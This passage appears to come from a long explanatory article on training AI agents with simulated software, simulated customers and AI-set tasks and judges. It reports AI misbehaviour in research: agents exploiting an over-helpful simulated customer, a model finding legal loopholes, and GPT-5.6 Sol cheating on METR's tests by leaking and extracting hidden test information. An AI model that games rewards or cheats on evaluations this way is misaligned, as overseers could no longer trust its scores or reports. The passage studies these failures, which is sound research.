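The comparison simulator for OpenClaw was Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model that scored 50.8 on the accuracy test. Practising with it left the agent's scores almost unchanged, while practising with the more accurate Qwen-AgentWorld raised both. This is the most direct evidence from these systems that accuracy matters, but it comes from only two simulators, which may also differ in other ways, such as how demanding they are. Neither simulator was trained specifically for OpenClaw, but the team built the 4,000 practice environments from a small number of real OpenClaw sessions.

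For the MCP tools, both columns used Qwen-AgentWorld, but the preferred version had extra instructions that specified the final state a successful agent should reach and when the simulator should return errors or incomplete results. The team thinks the results without instructions were poor because the simulator lacked information about the environment. That is plausible, but the instructions also made the tasks harder in useful ways, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. MCPMark's scripts and Tool Decathlon's checks of executed actions measured the final results, and the team kept the test tasks out of the training data.

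### Learning to search an invented web

Qwen-AgentWorld's search experiment is the clearest evidence that a simulator can be useful even if it is wrong about the world. The team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. One database ranked the 2029 smartphone market, with real brands but fictional phone models. Database queries supplied the correct answers, and the simulator wrote search results and web pages to match. An agent couldn't answer from memory because the facts were new to it.

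The researchers tested the agent on WideSearch, which requires agents to compile tables of information from the real web. Over 60 training steps, its score for individual table cells, which penalizes both wrong and missing entries, rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent that started from the same model but trained with a live search engine reached 45.6 in the same number of steps.

The simulated search engine was also deliberately made unlike a real one. Its summaries always left out part of the answer, so the agent had to open the pages. By the end of training, this agent opened about four pages per task, compared with 1.5 for the agent trained on the live search engine, whose summaries often contained enough information. The extra reading probably helped on WideSearch, which rewards complete tables, but it could waste time and money on everyday questions.

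In another experiment, the team trained an agent to predict how software would respond, without any practice at carrying out tasks. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. Its accuracy at predicting what would happen next during these tasks rose from 70% to 78%. Learning how computers behave therefore seems to help an agent even before it practises using one.

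### Checking replies against running code

In EnvSimBench, Liu and colleagues found that models often got a command's reply right but the new state wrong. They also showed which commands cause these errors. To get the correct replies and states, they ran 400 commands from 167 software environments as real code. Each model predicted the changes a command would make, and a program applied those changes and compared the result with the correct state.

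The seven models almost always left the state unchanged when a command required no changes. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to make several changes at once, as in GLM-5's results.

| Changes required | Reply exactly right | New state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 100% |
| 1 | 96% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 24% |
| 3 | 90% | 28% |
| 4 | 86% | 22% |
| 5 | 90% | 2% |
| 6 | 60% | 4% |
| 7 to 12 | 70% | 28% |

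The partial recovery in the last row comes from repetitive commands. Marking a holiday home as unavailable for ten days in a row makes ten changes that all follow one pattern. Checking a one-time password makes only five changes, but each is different, including marking the password as used, recording the time, and updating the count of attempts and the user's session. All seven models got at least one of these changes wrong.

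Exact matching is a harsh standard. No model can predict exactly when a program will run, and a wrong timestamp may not matter for training. But other errors can do serious harm. For example, if the simulator doesn't record that a password has been used, the agent may learn that it can use the same one twice. When a command required at least three changes and the model got the new state wrong, its reply was still exactly right in 50% to 64% of cases for four of the models.

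Long sessions are probably harder still. EnvSimBench gives the model the correct state before every command, whereas a simulator used to train agents usually has to reconstruct it from the transcript. The best model made single changes correctly 72% of the time. If errors were independent and nothing corrected them, its record of the state would be entirely correct after five such changes only 19% of the time.

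Liu and colleagues also trained a model with 4 billion parameters as a specialised simulator. It got the whole state right in 45.3% of all cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of the large models, but it too almost always failed when a command required five changes. When they used it in EnvScaler, a system that generates practice environments automatically, it produced 204 acceptable environments instead of 191. They acknowledge that this test is partly circular, because the filter that selects acceptable environments favours cases like those in the model's training data. They trained no agents in the new environments, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more accurate simulator produces better agents.

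### Environments written as code

EnvScaler addresses forgotten changes differently, by creating environments as runnable programs, such as a system for managing mutual funds or checking passwords. The program stores the state and updates it the same way every time. If the agent reserves three of 35 kettles, the stock stays at 32 however long the session lasts, and a verifier can read that number directly instead of judging from the transcript.

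According to Liu and colleagues, the pipeline keeps a generated environment only if it is at least 85% accurate in testing.

A generated program can run without errors and still misrepresent the workplace it simulates. For example, if the simulated shop accepts every refund request but the real one requires a receipt, the agent will learn not to ask for receipts. EnvSimBench can't detect this mistake because it uses the generated program as the ground truth, so someone has to compare the program's rules with those of the real workplace.

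A builder can also combine the two methods, as the Qwen Team did for search. A database held the invented facts and supplied the correct answers, while a language model wrote web pages based on those facts. In a simulated shop, ordinary code could track the stock and accounts, and a language model could write the emails.

### Does the simulator have to be accurate?

Useful training has not required accurate facts. Tang and colleagues argued that an agent can learn to use a weather service even if the weather it reports is false, and the search experiment, which tested agents on the real web, supports this. A simulator's overall accuracy score is also a poor guide to how much training will help across different kinds of task. Qwen-AgentWorld was much worse at imitating real search engines than at imitating MCP tools, yet it produced its largest gain in search. Practice with the simulated tools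 helped little until the team added instructions.

The simulator must be right about which actions succeed. An agent can practise with an imaginary customer's booking, but if the simulated airline accepts a cancellation that the real one would refuse, the agent learns to make cancellations that will fail. Some real practice can correct such errors, which may be why 5,000 steps of it helped DreamGym's agents so much on WebShop.

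Varied tasks and consistent replies both seem to help, and they may be enough for learning to use familiar software once the simulator gets the basic rules right. The evidence isn't conclusive, because none of these experiments made a simulator less accurate while keeping its tasks equally varied and its replies equally consistent. The language models had also learned much about websites, command lines and office tools from existing text and recordings, so even the invented environments followed many real rules.

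This makes the results hard to extend to an agent that prices kettles. The search agent could learn from false facts because it was learning to look facts up, and on the real web it found the true ones. A pricing agent can't look up how many people will buy a kettle at $45, so it has to learn this from the simulated customers, just as the search agent learned from its simulated search engine to open more pages.

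## Experiments with simulated users

Simulated customers are harder to check than simulated software. When a language model imitates a stock system, a researcher can run the same command on the real system and compare the replies. Customers provide no such reference, because two people with the same complaint will write different things to the same agent. A simulator therefore has to match a range of behaviour instead of one correct answer. Replies also depend heavily on hidden factors, such as what the customer knows and how much patience they have left. Old transcripts help only partly, because a newly trained agent may ask questions that no customer in them had to answer.

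Errors in a simulated user can also go unnoticed. *UserProxyBench* (2026), a test of language models that play users, points out that these models control when the agent gets information, what it observes and sometimes actions on the user's side. Their most common failure had almost no effect on the agent's reward, so a developer who watches only the reward would probably miss it. But *UserProxyBench* checks only whether a simulated user keeps to its assigned role, not whether it behaves like a person, which can't be tested without people.

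### Real people in the customer's role

In the largest such comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran all of τ-bench with human customers. τ-bench is the predecessor of τ²-Bench, the customer-service test that Li and colleagues used. Normally a language model plays a customer from a description, while the agent looks up records, applies the company's rules and changes orders or bookings. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), τ-bench has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. The agent succeeds only if its replies contain all the required information and the final database exactly matches the expected one.

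Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Participants read instructions for playing a customer, typed messages in that role and then rated the agent. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers. Every conversation used the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the same scoring rule, so any systematic difference in results had to come from whoever played the customer.

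To compare the simulated customers with the real ones, the researchers created the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores:

- Communication style covers features such as politeness, the length of messages and how much that length varies.
- Information pattern measures how much the customer reveals and how early.
- Clarification covers expressions of doubt or certainty, questions, and challenges to the agent.
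- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.
- Outcome calibration measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulated customer as with people, on tasks of similar difficulty.
- Evaluation measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

The first four scores come from counts. If a feature appears at rate M in the simulated messages and H in the human ones, its score is 100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H). For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. For outcome calibration, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, calculated the average gap in success rate, weighted by the number of tasks at each level, and subtracted it from 100. The evaluation score is 100 minus the average difference in ratings,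 as a percentage of the scale.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 30.8 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 56.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 80.0 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Evaluation | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 62.0 |

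People scored 92.7 instead of 100 because the three human groups also differed from one another. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the 31 models, scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, models that were better at general tasks weren't reliably better at playing customers. The error-reaction scores are less certain than they look because the word counts behind them cover all of a customer's messages, not just those sent right after the agent made a mistake.

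### Customers who are too easy to serve

People were terser than GPT-4o, with 29% of their messages three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In a task about returning an air purifier, the person typed a name and a postcode, added details only when asked, and took eight turns. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. When the agent found the wrong flight booking in another task, the person replied "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised for not knowing the right booking number and asked the agent to add three bags to the trip it had found.

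Simulated users also ask for more at once in other kinds of conversation. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones about planning trips, meals, gifts and ways to learn a skill. People more often worked towards a plan step by step, while simulated users more often requested a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The comparison is less controlled than that of Zhou and colleagues, because the people and the simulated users had different sets of tasks and partly different assistants.

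Such customers make the agent look better than it is, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the τ-bench tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models as customers than with people.

Their explanation is convincing, but the participants' own mistakes may account for some of the gap. Someone who forgets part of the instructions can end up with the wrong database entry even if the agent did everything they asked. The researchers used GPT-5 to discard human conversations with poor role-playing, which should have removed the worst cases. Similarly, they think the four models trained specially to imitate people all produced lower success rates than the participants did because the models were bad at following complicated instructions.

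Telling a model to be more difficult is not enough to make it act like a human user. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the share expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, about twice the human rate, and signs of emotion became rarer. Overall, the model's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

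### What the automatic reward leaves out

The participants' judgements had little relation to the automatic reward. They judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and failed or only partly successful in a third of those with a reward of 1. They rated the agent's efficiency, its human-likeness and the overall interaction nearly the same in both groups of conversations.

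A customer's satisfaction doesn't always show whether the agent acted correctly. A customer may be delighted with a refund that breaks the company's rules, but the correct reward is still 0. An agent can also earn a reward of 1 for properly refusing a request, even though the customer gets nothing. When participants reported that a policy had prevented success and that the agent had explained this clearly, the reward was 1 in 81% of cases. τ-bench also has known faults in some of its tasks and scoring.

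Still, the reward measures almost nothing about how people experienced the service. This flaw is in the scoring, not in the simulated customers, and it means that an agent trained on the reward learns to get the database right but has no incentive to avoid annoying customers.

A language model's ratings are a poor substitute for the missing ratings from people. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as people did, it scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher, on a scale with only three options. It also overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again, but slightly underestimated how often the agent had completed the task. Training on GPT-5.1's ratings could therefore reward replies that people find robotic.

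### Changing the simulated user during training

The τ-bench comparison can't show how much an unrealistic customer harms training, because GPT-5.2 did not learn from any of these conversations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users, then had people choose between the trained copies.

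Each simulated user had a goal, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely, which the assistant had to infer from the conversation. After at most five exchanges, two language models that knew the goal scored the conversation, and the average of their scores was the reward. The starting assistant, training method and scoring models stayed the same throughout.

All the main simulated users ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest followed a prompt to play a user. The second did the same but began with a real person's opening message, and the third was given varied personalities, such as an impatient one. For the fourth, the researchers trained the model further to write the human side of conversations from WildChat, a large collection of real chats with OpenAI's chatbots.

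In the study with people, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side, and chose the better reply at each of at least five turns. The researchers also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that they hadn't used for training. Each conversation has a checklist of about 11 requirements for the assistant's next reply, and three other language models graded the replies.

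| Simulated user in training | WildBench requirements met | Preferred by people to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Model with a simple prompt | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Model with a real opening message | 56.6% | Not tested |
| Model with varied personalities | 57.7% | Not tested |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 61.5% | 58.1% |

People showed no detectable preference between the assistant trained with the simplest simulated user and the untrained assistant. They preferred the assistant trained with the most realistic user to the untrained one 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%), where 50% would mean no preference. They also preferred it to the assistant trained with the simplest user 57.3% of the time. Both preferences are modest, but the second comes from changing only the simulated user.

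On WildBench, the realistic user's advantage over the simplest one was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics and programming. These tasks usually have a correct answer, so the result depends less on how the user behaves. A crude simulated user may therefore be less of a problem when training an agent to fix software than when training one to help people write.

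A larger model helped only when it was trained on real messages. Using a newer 32-billion-parameter model to simulate the user with varied personalities raised the WildBench result to 59.2%, which was not a significant improvement. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on real messages raised it to 64.8%. That model was the best simulated user in the study, but the researchers did not test the assistant trained with it on people.

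The training scores would have been very misleading. With the simplest simulated user, practice raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. When the researchers tested the same assistant with the simulated user trained on real messages, the gain was 12 points, and with people there was no gain. The more realistic simulated user still showed a benefit that people didn't notice, perhaps partly because the same two models gave the scores in training and in the simulated test. The assistant could have learned to give responses that those models score highly.

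These results seem to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate people did badly. One of them, UserLM-8B, was also trained on WildChat in much the same way, but it scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. WildChat consists of people asking a chatbot for help with their own tasks, so it contains few examples of anyone playing an airline passenger with a fixed booking number and a list of demands. Real messages are probably most useful when they come from the same kind of conversation as the simulation. Neither study trained a customer-service agent and then tested it on people, so we don't know which simulated customer would train the best agent.

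Even suitable data can become outdated as the assistant improves, because users respond to what it writes. The WildChat messages used in training were replies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Suh and colleagues found that their best assistant also did well with a second simulated user, based on later conversations with other models. But they warn that a simulated user has to stay realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes.

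### Exploiting a simulated customer

An agent can also learn to exploit a particular simulated customer. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, observed signs of this while training customer-service agents in automatically generated companies, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customers. Each company's database enforces its rules, and the reward depends on how close the agent brings the records to the required final state.

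The researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter agent with a simulated customer set to a temperature of either 0.1, which made its wording very predictable, or 1.0, which made it more varied. The agent learned faster and earned higher rewards with the predictable customer.

They then tested both agents on τ²-Bench with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The agent trained with the predictable customer improved its retail score until about 600 or 700 training steps, and then its score fell sharply. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, its score stayed high throughout. The agent trained with the varied customer earned lower rewards in training. With GPT-4.1, however, its scores held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

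Zeng and colleagues call this "user-simulator hacking". They suggest that the agent learned to phrase its questions in ways that got extra hints or favourable answers from DeepSeek-V3.2. If so, this is model exploitation rather than reward hacking, because the database check was sound but the simulated customer was too helpful. However, they don't show a conversation in which this happens, and the agent may instead have become so used to one style of reply that it handled others badly. In either case, the rising reward did not reveal the problem, and a test with the original customer would not have revealed it either.

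This also affects the main result of *LOGIGEN*. The best agent scored 79.5% on τ²-Bench, almost level with GPT-5 at 80.0%. However, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the agent's test, as it had in training, whereas GPT-4.1 played the customer in GPT-5's test. The agent did train at the higher temperature, which should have limited the problem, but the two scores aren't directly comparable.

Randomness helped in the same way when Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller in their learned copy of Doom. But the customer experiment used GPT-4.1, another language model, so it doesn't show that the agent trained with the varied customer would do better with people.

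### The right average with too little variety

Higher temperature makes simulated people differ from one another, though not necessarily in the ways real people do. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, compared simulated and human responses in nine published experiments in operations management, the study of how firms handle stock, suppliers and queues. They gave 11 language models the same instructions and decisions as the original participants and generated the same number of responses.

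The models often reproduced the main effects. In one experiment, participants had to order stock before they knew how much they would sell. People tend to order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, and nearly all the models made the same mistakes. The best models reproduced the findings of seven of the nine experiments. But the strength of an effect could be wrong. In a forecasting experiment, the ideal reaction to a forecasting error in a stable market was 0, while people's was 0.59 and GPT-4's was 0.16.

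The distribution of simulated answers usually matched the human distribution poorly, as measured by the Wasserstein distance between them. In the stock experiment, people's orders for the high-profit product varied widely, while the models chose from only a few quantities. For Llama-70B, one of the better models, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the mismatch in four experiments.

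Asking Llama-70B to explain its reasoning first mostly changed the average answer and made the match worse in some experiments. Adjusting the temperature and related settings worked more consistently, and some small models then did as well as or better than larger ones with default settings. The researchers did not test models built for step-by-step reasoning, so newer systems may do better.

The models had more trouble when simulated people had to learn from one another. In one experiment, four customers decided in turn whether to order a product, and each order lengthened the delivery time for the next customer. If some customers know the product's quality, a long wait suggests that it is good and a short wait suggests that it is bad. Some models responded correctly to the long wait and others to the short one, but none responded correctly to both. Simulations of whole markets or economies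 may have the same problem, because they involve many shoppers or households reacting to one another.

An agent trained on such people can learn the wrong policy even if their average is exactly right. Suppose ten people visit the kettle shop each day, and the most they would pay is $32 on average. In the simulator, every visitor has exactly this limit. In reality, five would pay up to $24 and the other five up to $40. If a kettle costs the shop $20 and W is a visitor's limit, the expected daily profit at price p is

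10 × (p − $20) × P(W ≥ p).

The formula depends on how many people would pay each price, which can't be worked out from the average alone. In the simulator, the best price is $32, which sells ten kettles and earns $120. At that price, the real shop sells five and earns $60. It could earn $100 by charging $40, but the agent would never learn this, because nobody in the simulator pays more than $32.

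Similarly, if the simulated customers used to train a complaint-answering agent are all moderately patient, the agent gets no practice with the few customers who type "No" and leave.

More variety helps only if it resembles the variety among real people. If the builder spreads the simulated visitors' limits evenly between $22 and $42, which keeps the average at $32, the agent will learn to charge $31. At that price, the real shop earns $55 a day, even less than before.

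## Experiments in which AI sets the tasks and gives the scores

Making simulated customers more realistic can't prevent reward hacking. If the verifier gives full marks whenever the agent writes "Your refund is on its way", the agent will learn to write that sentence without issuing the refund. The danger is greater when AI also invents the tasks and scores the answers, because there may then be no person checking the work.

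### What different verifiers can detect

A verifier can be a program that runs the agent's answer. If the task is to write code that adds sales tax, the verifier tries the code on several prices and compares the results with the correct totals. Confident wording doesn't affect the score. But the verifier checks only those prices, so code that merely stores the answers for them also gets full marks. The verifier also can't detect that a task is pointless.

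When a task changes records, the verifier can compare the final records with the correct ones, as τ-bench does with its database. This catches an agent that promises a refund without paying it, but not one that is rude or looks through another customer's file, because neither behavior changes the records.

This kind of check also needs access to the state, which commercial video games usually hide. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind therefore tested a game-playing agent partly with programs that read pop-up messages and menus on the screen. An agent can trigger a message by accident, so where possible the team counted a success only if the text stayed on the screen for several seconds. For tasks that no program could check, five people watched each video of the agent, because raters did not always agree.

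A language model acting as judge can score almost anything, including the tone of a letter or a video of a game, without anyone writing an exact rule for success. But it may misread what happened or reward a convincing claim. The simulator that the Qwen Team trained, for instance, raised its score by adding remarks that everything was correct.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on programming problems that it invented itself. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out one of these from the others. If the program doubles a number and adds one, for example, the model may have to predict the output for the input 5, find an input that produces 11, or write the program from several examples of inputs and outputs. An ordinary Python interpreter runs the programs to provide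 the right answers.

The same model gets a reward for setting good problems. It attempts each problem several times, and the reward is 1 − r, where r is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. This formula gives the highest rewards for problems that the model nearly always gets wrong, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours moderate difficulty. The reward is 0.875 for a problem the model solves once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one it solves half the time.

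The training program runs each problem before using it and rejects any that crash, use software packages that could damage the computer, or give different outputs in two runs. The last check can miss randomness, because a program that flips a fair coin gives the same result twice half the time. Excluding random programs also limits what the model can practise. A day's sales at the kettle shop depend on who walks in, so there is no single correct value for Python to compare with the model's answer.

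Training began with one trivial program, which returns whatever it receives. The table shows the average of each model's scores in coding and mathematics.

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

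These gains are credible because the tests were standard benchmarks that the model neither set nor marked. The 7-billion-parameter model also scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems selected by people. Most of its gain was in mathematics, where it improved by 15.2 points after practising only on code.

Some of the improvement may be easy to get in other ways. The general version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scores 39.8 before it is trained to follow instructions, and the standard instruction-trained version scores 46.7. For Llama, practice on human-selected problems worked slightly better than practice on invented ones. The term "zero data" applies only to this stage of training, because all the models had already learned from vast amounts of human writing and code.

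Python also checks only the answer, so the reward does not penalise a model for undesirable reasoning. Zhao and colleagues report that the Llama model occasionally produced worrying thoughts, which they call an "uh-oh moment".

### SIMA 2

The SIMA Team used Gemini, Google's family of language models, to set tasks in video games and score the attempts, because a code interpreter can't decide whether a character has, for example, put out a campfire. One Gemini model sets a task that looks achievable from the current position in the game. The agent, SIMA 2, is a smaller Gemini model trained further on games, and it attempts the task using a keyboard and mouse. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent finished the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of at least 50 counts as success.

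The scoring standard still came from people. The team collected pairs of attempts in which people had chosen the better one, then adjusted Gemini's judging instructions until its scores agreed with those choices. Gemini could then score new attempts without human help.

The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or opening a certain menu. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

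However, the same judge supplied the rewards and measured this improvement. If it regularly scored standing near a campfire as putting it out, the agent could learn to stand near campfires and appear to improve. The judge's score also favours directness, so an agent can outscore a person who completes the same task but looks around on the way. For other tests in ASKA, the team used programs that read on-screen text, and those programs would have given a more independent result here.

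A longer test provides better evidence. Gemini first chose the agent's practice tasks, concentrating on weaker skills such as using the game's unfamiliar crafting menu. The researchers then gave the agent step-by-step instructions for progressing through the game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game's rules determine whether a player can build a shelter, so this success doesn't depend on Gemini's judgment, though people had planned the steps.

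The team also trained the agent in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a world model that creates places to explore. The agent's scores often rose by 25 points or more, and they also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not trained. But here neural networks produced both the world and the score, so it is hard to tell whether an apparent success reflects a useful skill or a mistake by either network.

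### Loopholes in simulated laws

A rule can be flawed even when a verifier applies it correctly. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training teaches a model to exploit flawed laws and regulations. The study used 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 were based on real rules with known loopholes, leaving out the amendments that later closed them. Another 20 were invented, with planted loopholes, and the other 20 retold the invented ones in fantasy settings.

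The model being trained, a Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, read the rules and a list of what earned or lost points, then wrote a plan. Gemini 3 Flash translated the plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out the consequences and added up the points. Whenever a plan successfully exploited a loophole, the program added a rule against it before the next round. The prompt included a request for a high score but no mention of loopholes.

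In one case, a traveller earned a point for each dollar saved on a flight and 50 points for arriving. The model's plan included "hidden city" tickets, where the traveller books a cheaper flight to a place further on and gets off at the connection. The plan also recommended taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would continue to the last stop, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts separate from these bookings. The plan exploited gaps that nine of the ten amendments on the researchers' list address.

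In another case, about drug patents, the model first found the trick of delaying cheaper generic drugs with repeated 30-month stays, a tactic that the US Congress restricted in 2003. It then found the trick of paying generic manufacturers to stay off the market, a practice that the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013.

Liu and colleagues compared training with two kinds of search that left the model unchanged. They allowed each method the same number of plans. The table shows the share of known loopholes each method found.

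| Method | Real rules | Invented rules | Fantasy versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many plans from the untrained model | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeatedly combining and altering the best plans | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Training on the points earned | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

On the real rules, 91% of the trained model's strategies matched a known loophole. But the untrained model had already found over half of the loopholes, so training added less than this result suggests. The real loopholes are also public knowledge, so the model's earlier training data may have described them. That knowledge is less useful on the fantasy versions of the rules, where training did worse than asking the untrained model for many plans.

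Training on the real rules seemed to teach the model something general. The best version of this model found at least 15 percentage points more loopholes in the invented and fantasy systems than models trained directly on those systems. The comparison somewhat favors training on the real rules, because it uses whichever version did best.

### Did the model exploit the rules or the simulator?

A high score doesn't prove that a plan would work. The model may have learned to write plans that Gemini misread or scored too generously, in which case it was exploiting the simulator instead of the rules.

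Liu and colleagues collected 441 pairs of plans from the real rule systems. Both plans in a pair answered the same prompt at the same stage of training, but only one had earned points. The researchers showed the model each pair in both orders and asked which plan would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, little better than guessing. Its accuracy was 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when that plan came second, so it tended to choose the plan it read first.

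Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model wasn't just exploiting what the simulator happens to reward. The argument would be weak even if the result were clearer, because training reinforces whatever earns points, whether or not the model can predict the score. A model that can't recognise the successful plan also hasn't shown that it understands the loophole, so the test doesn't support one explanation over the other.

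The researchers also asked people to check how Gemini had translated 64 plans into actions, with two judges for each plan. The judges accepted the translation in 115 of 128 judgements, or 89.8%. This figure includes 18 plans for which Gemini recorded no actions, and both judges accepted every one of these. For the other 46 plans, both judges accepted only 74% of the translations. The judges didn't see the consequences or points that Gemini calculated afterwards, so the check covers only the first step of the scoring.

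The match with real history is more convincing, because a plan that only confused the simulator would be unlikely to use a loophole that regulators later closed. Gemini also judged these matches, but people agreed with it on 93 of 100 sampled cases. The matches support the claim that the model found real loopholes, but they don't show how much money or harm those loopholes would involve outside the simulation.

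### Correct programs that fail the test

Faulty scoring also distorts measurements of what AI can do. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source software. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

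- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details that a correct solution didn't need. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single mathematical error, but the tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

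The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. But those flagged still number about 82, or 16% of the 500. A model that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so further differences between leading models' scores were weak evidence of differences in their ability to program.

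Some models could pass unfair tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` option that the description did not specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from a later version of the software. Using such tests as a reward would train the model to recall or guess hidden details, and would penalize some correct work.

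OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that too and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of these have tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least a tenth of all the tasks were broken ones that the models passed.

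### One model, 11 hours or 270

How cheating is scored can affect a measurement more than anything else. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model used hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it treats such attempts.

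| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's usual method gives the lowest of the three figures, but METR doesn't consider any of them reliable. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures is also a problem, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR used other test results from OpenAI and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

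In training, a verifier that misses cheating like this would also reward it.

### Hidden tests, several judges and audits

Hiding some of the tests makes it harder to pass by memorising answers. When the model in *Absolute Zero* has to write a program from examples, it gets only half of them, and Python also runs the program on the rest, so a program that merely lists the visible answers fails. In their main results, Zhao and colleagues don't separate the effect of hiding examples from that of the rest of their method. Hidden tests work only if the agent can't get at them, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows, and they can reject good work if they check for requirements that weren't in the task, as SWE-bench Verified shows.

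Using several judges helps but still leaves many errors. Three experts had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but the later audit still found about 82 faulty ones. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI compared two ways of reviewing the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had marked as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 to be broken, while panels of five engineers found 249.

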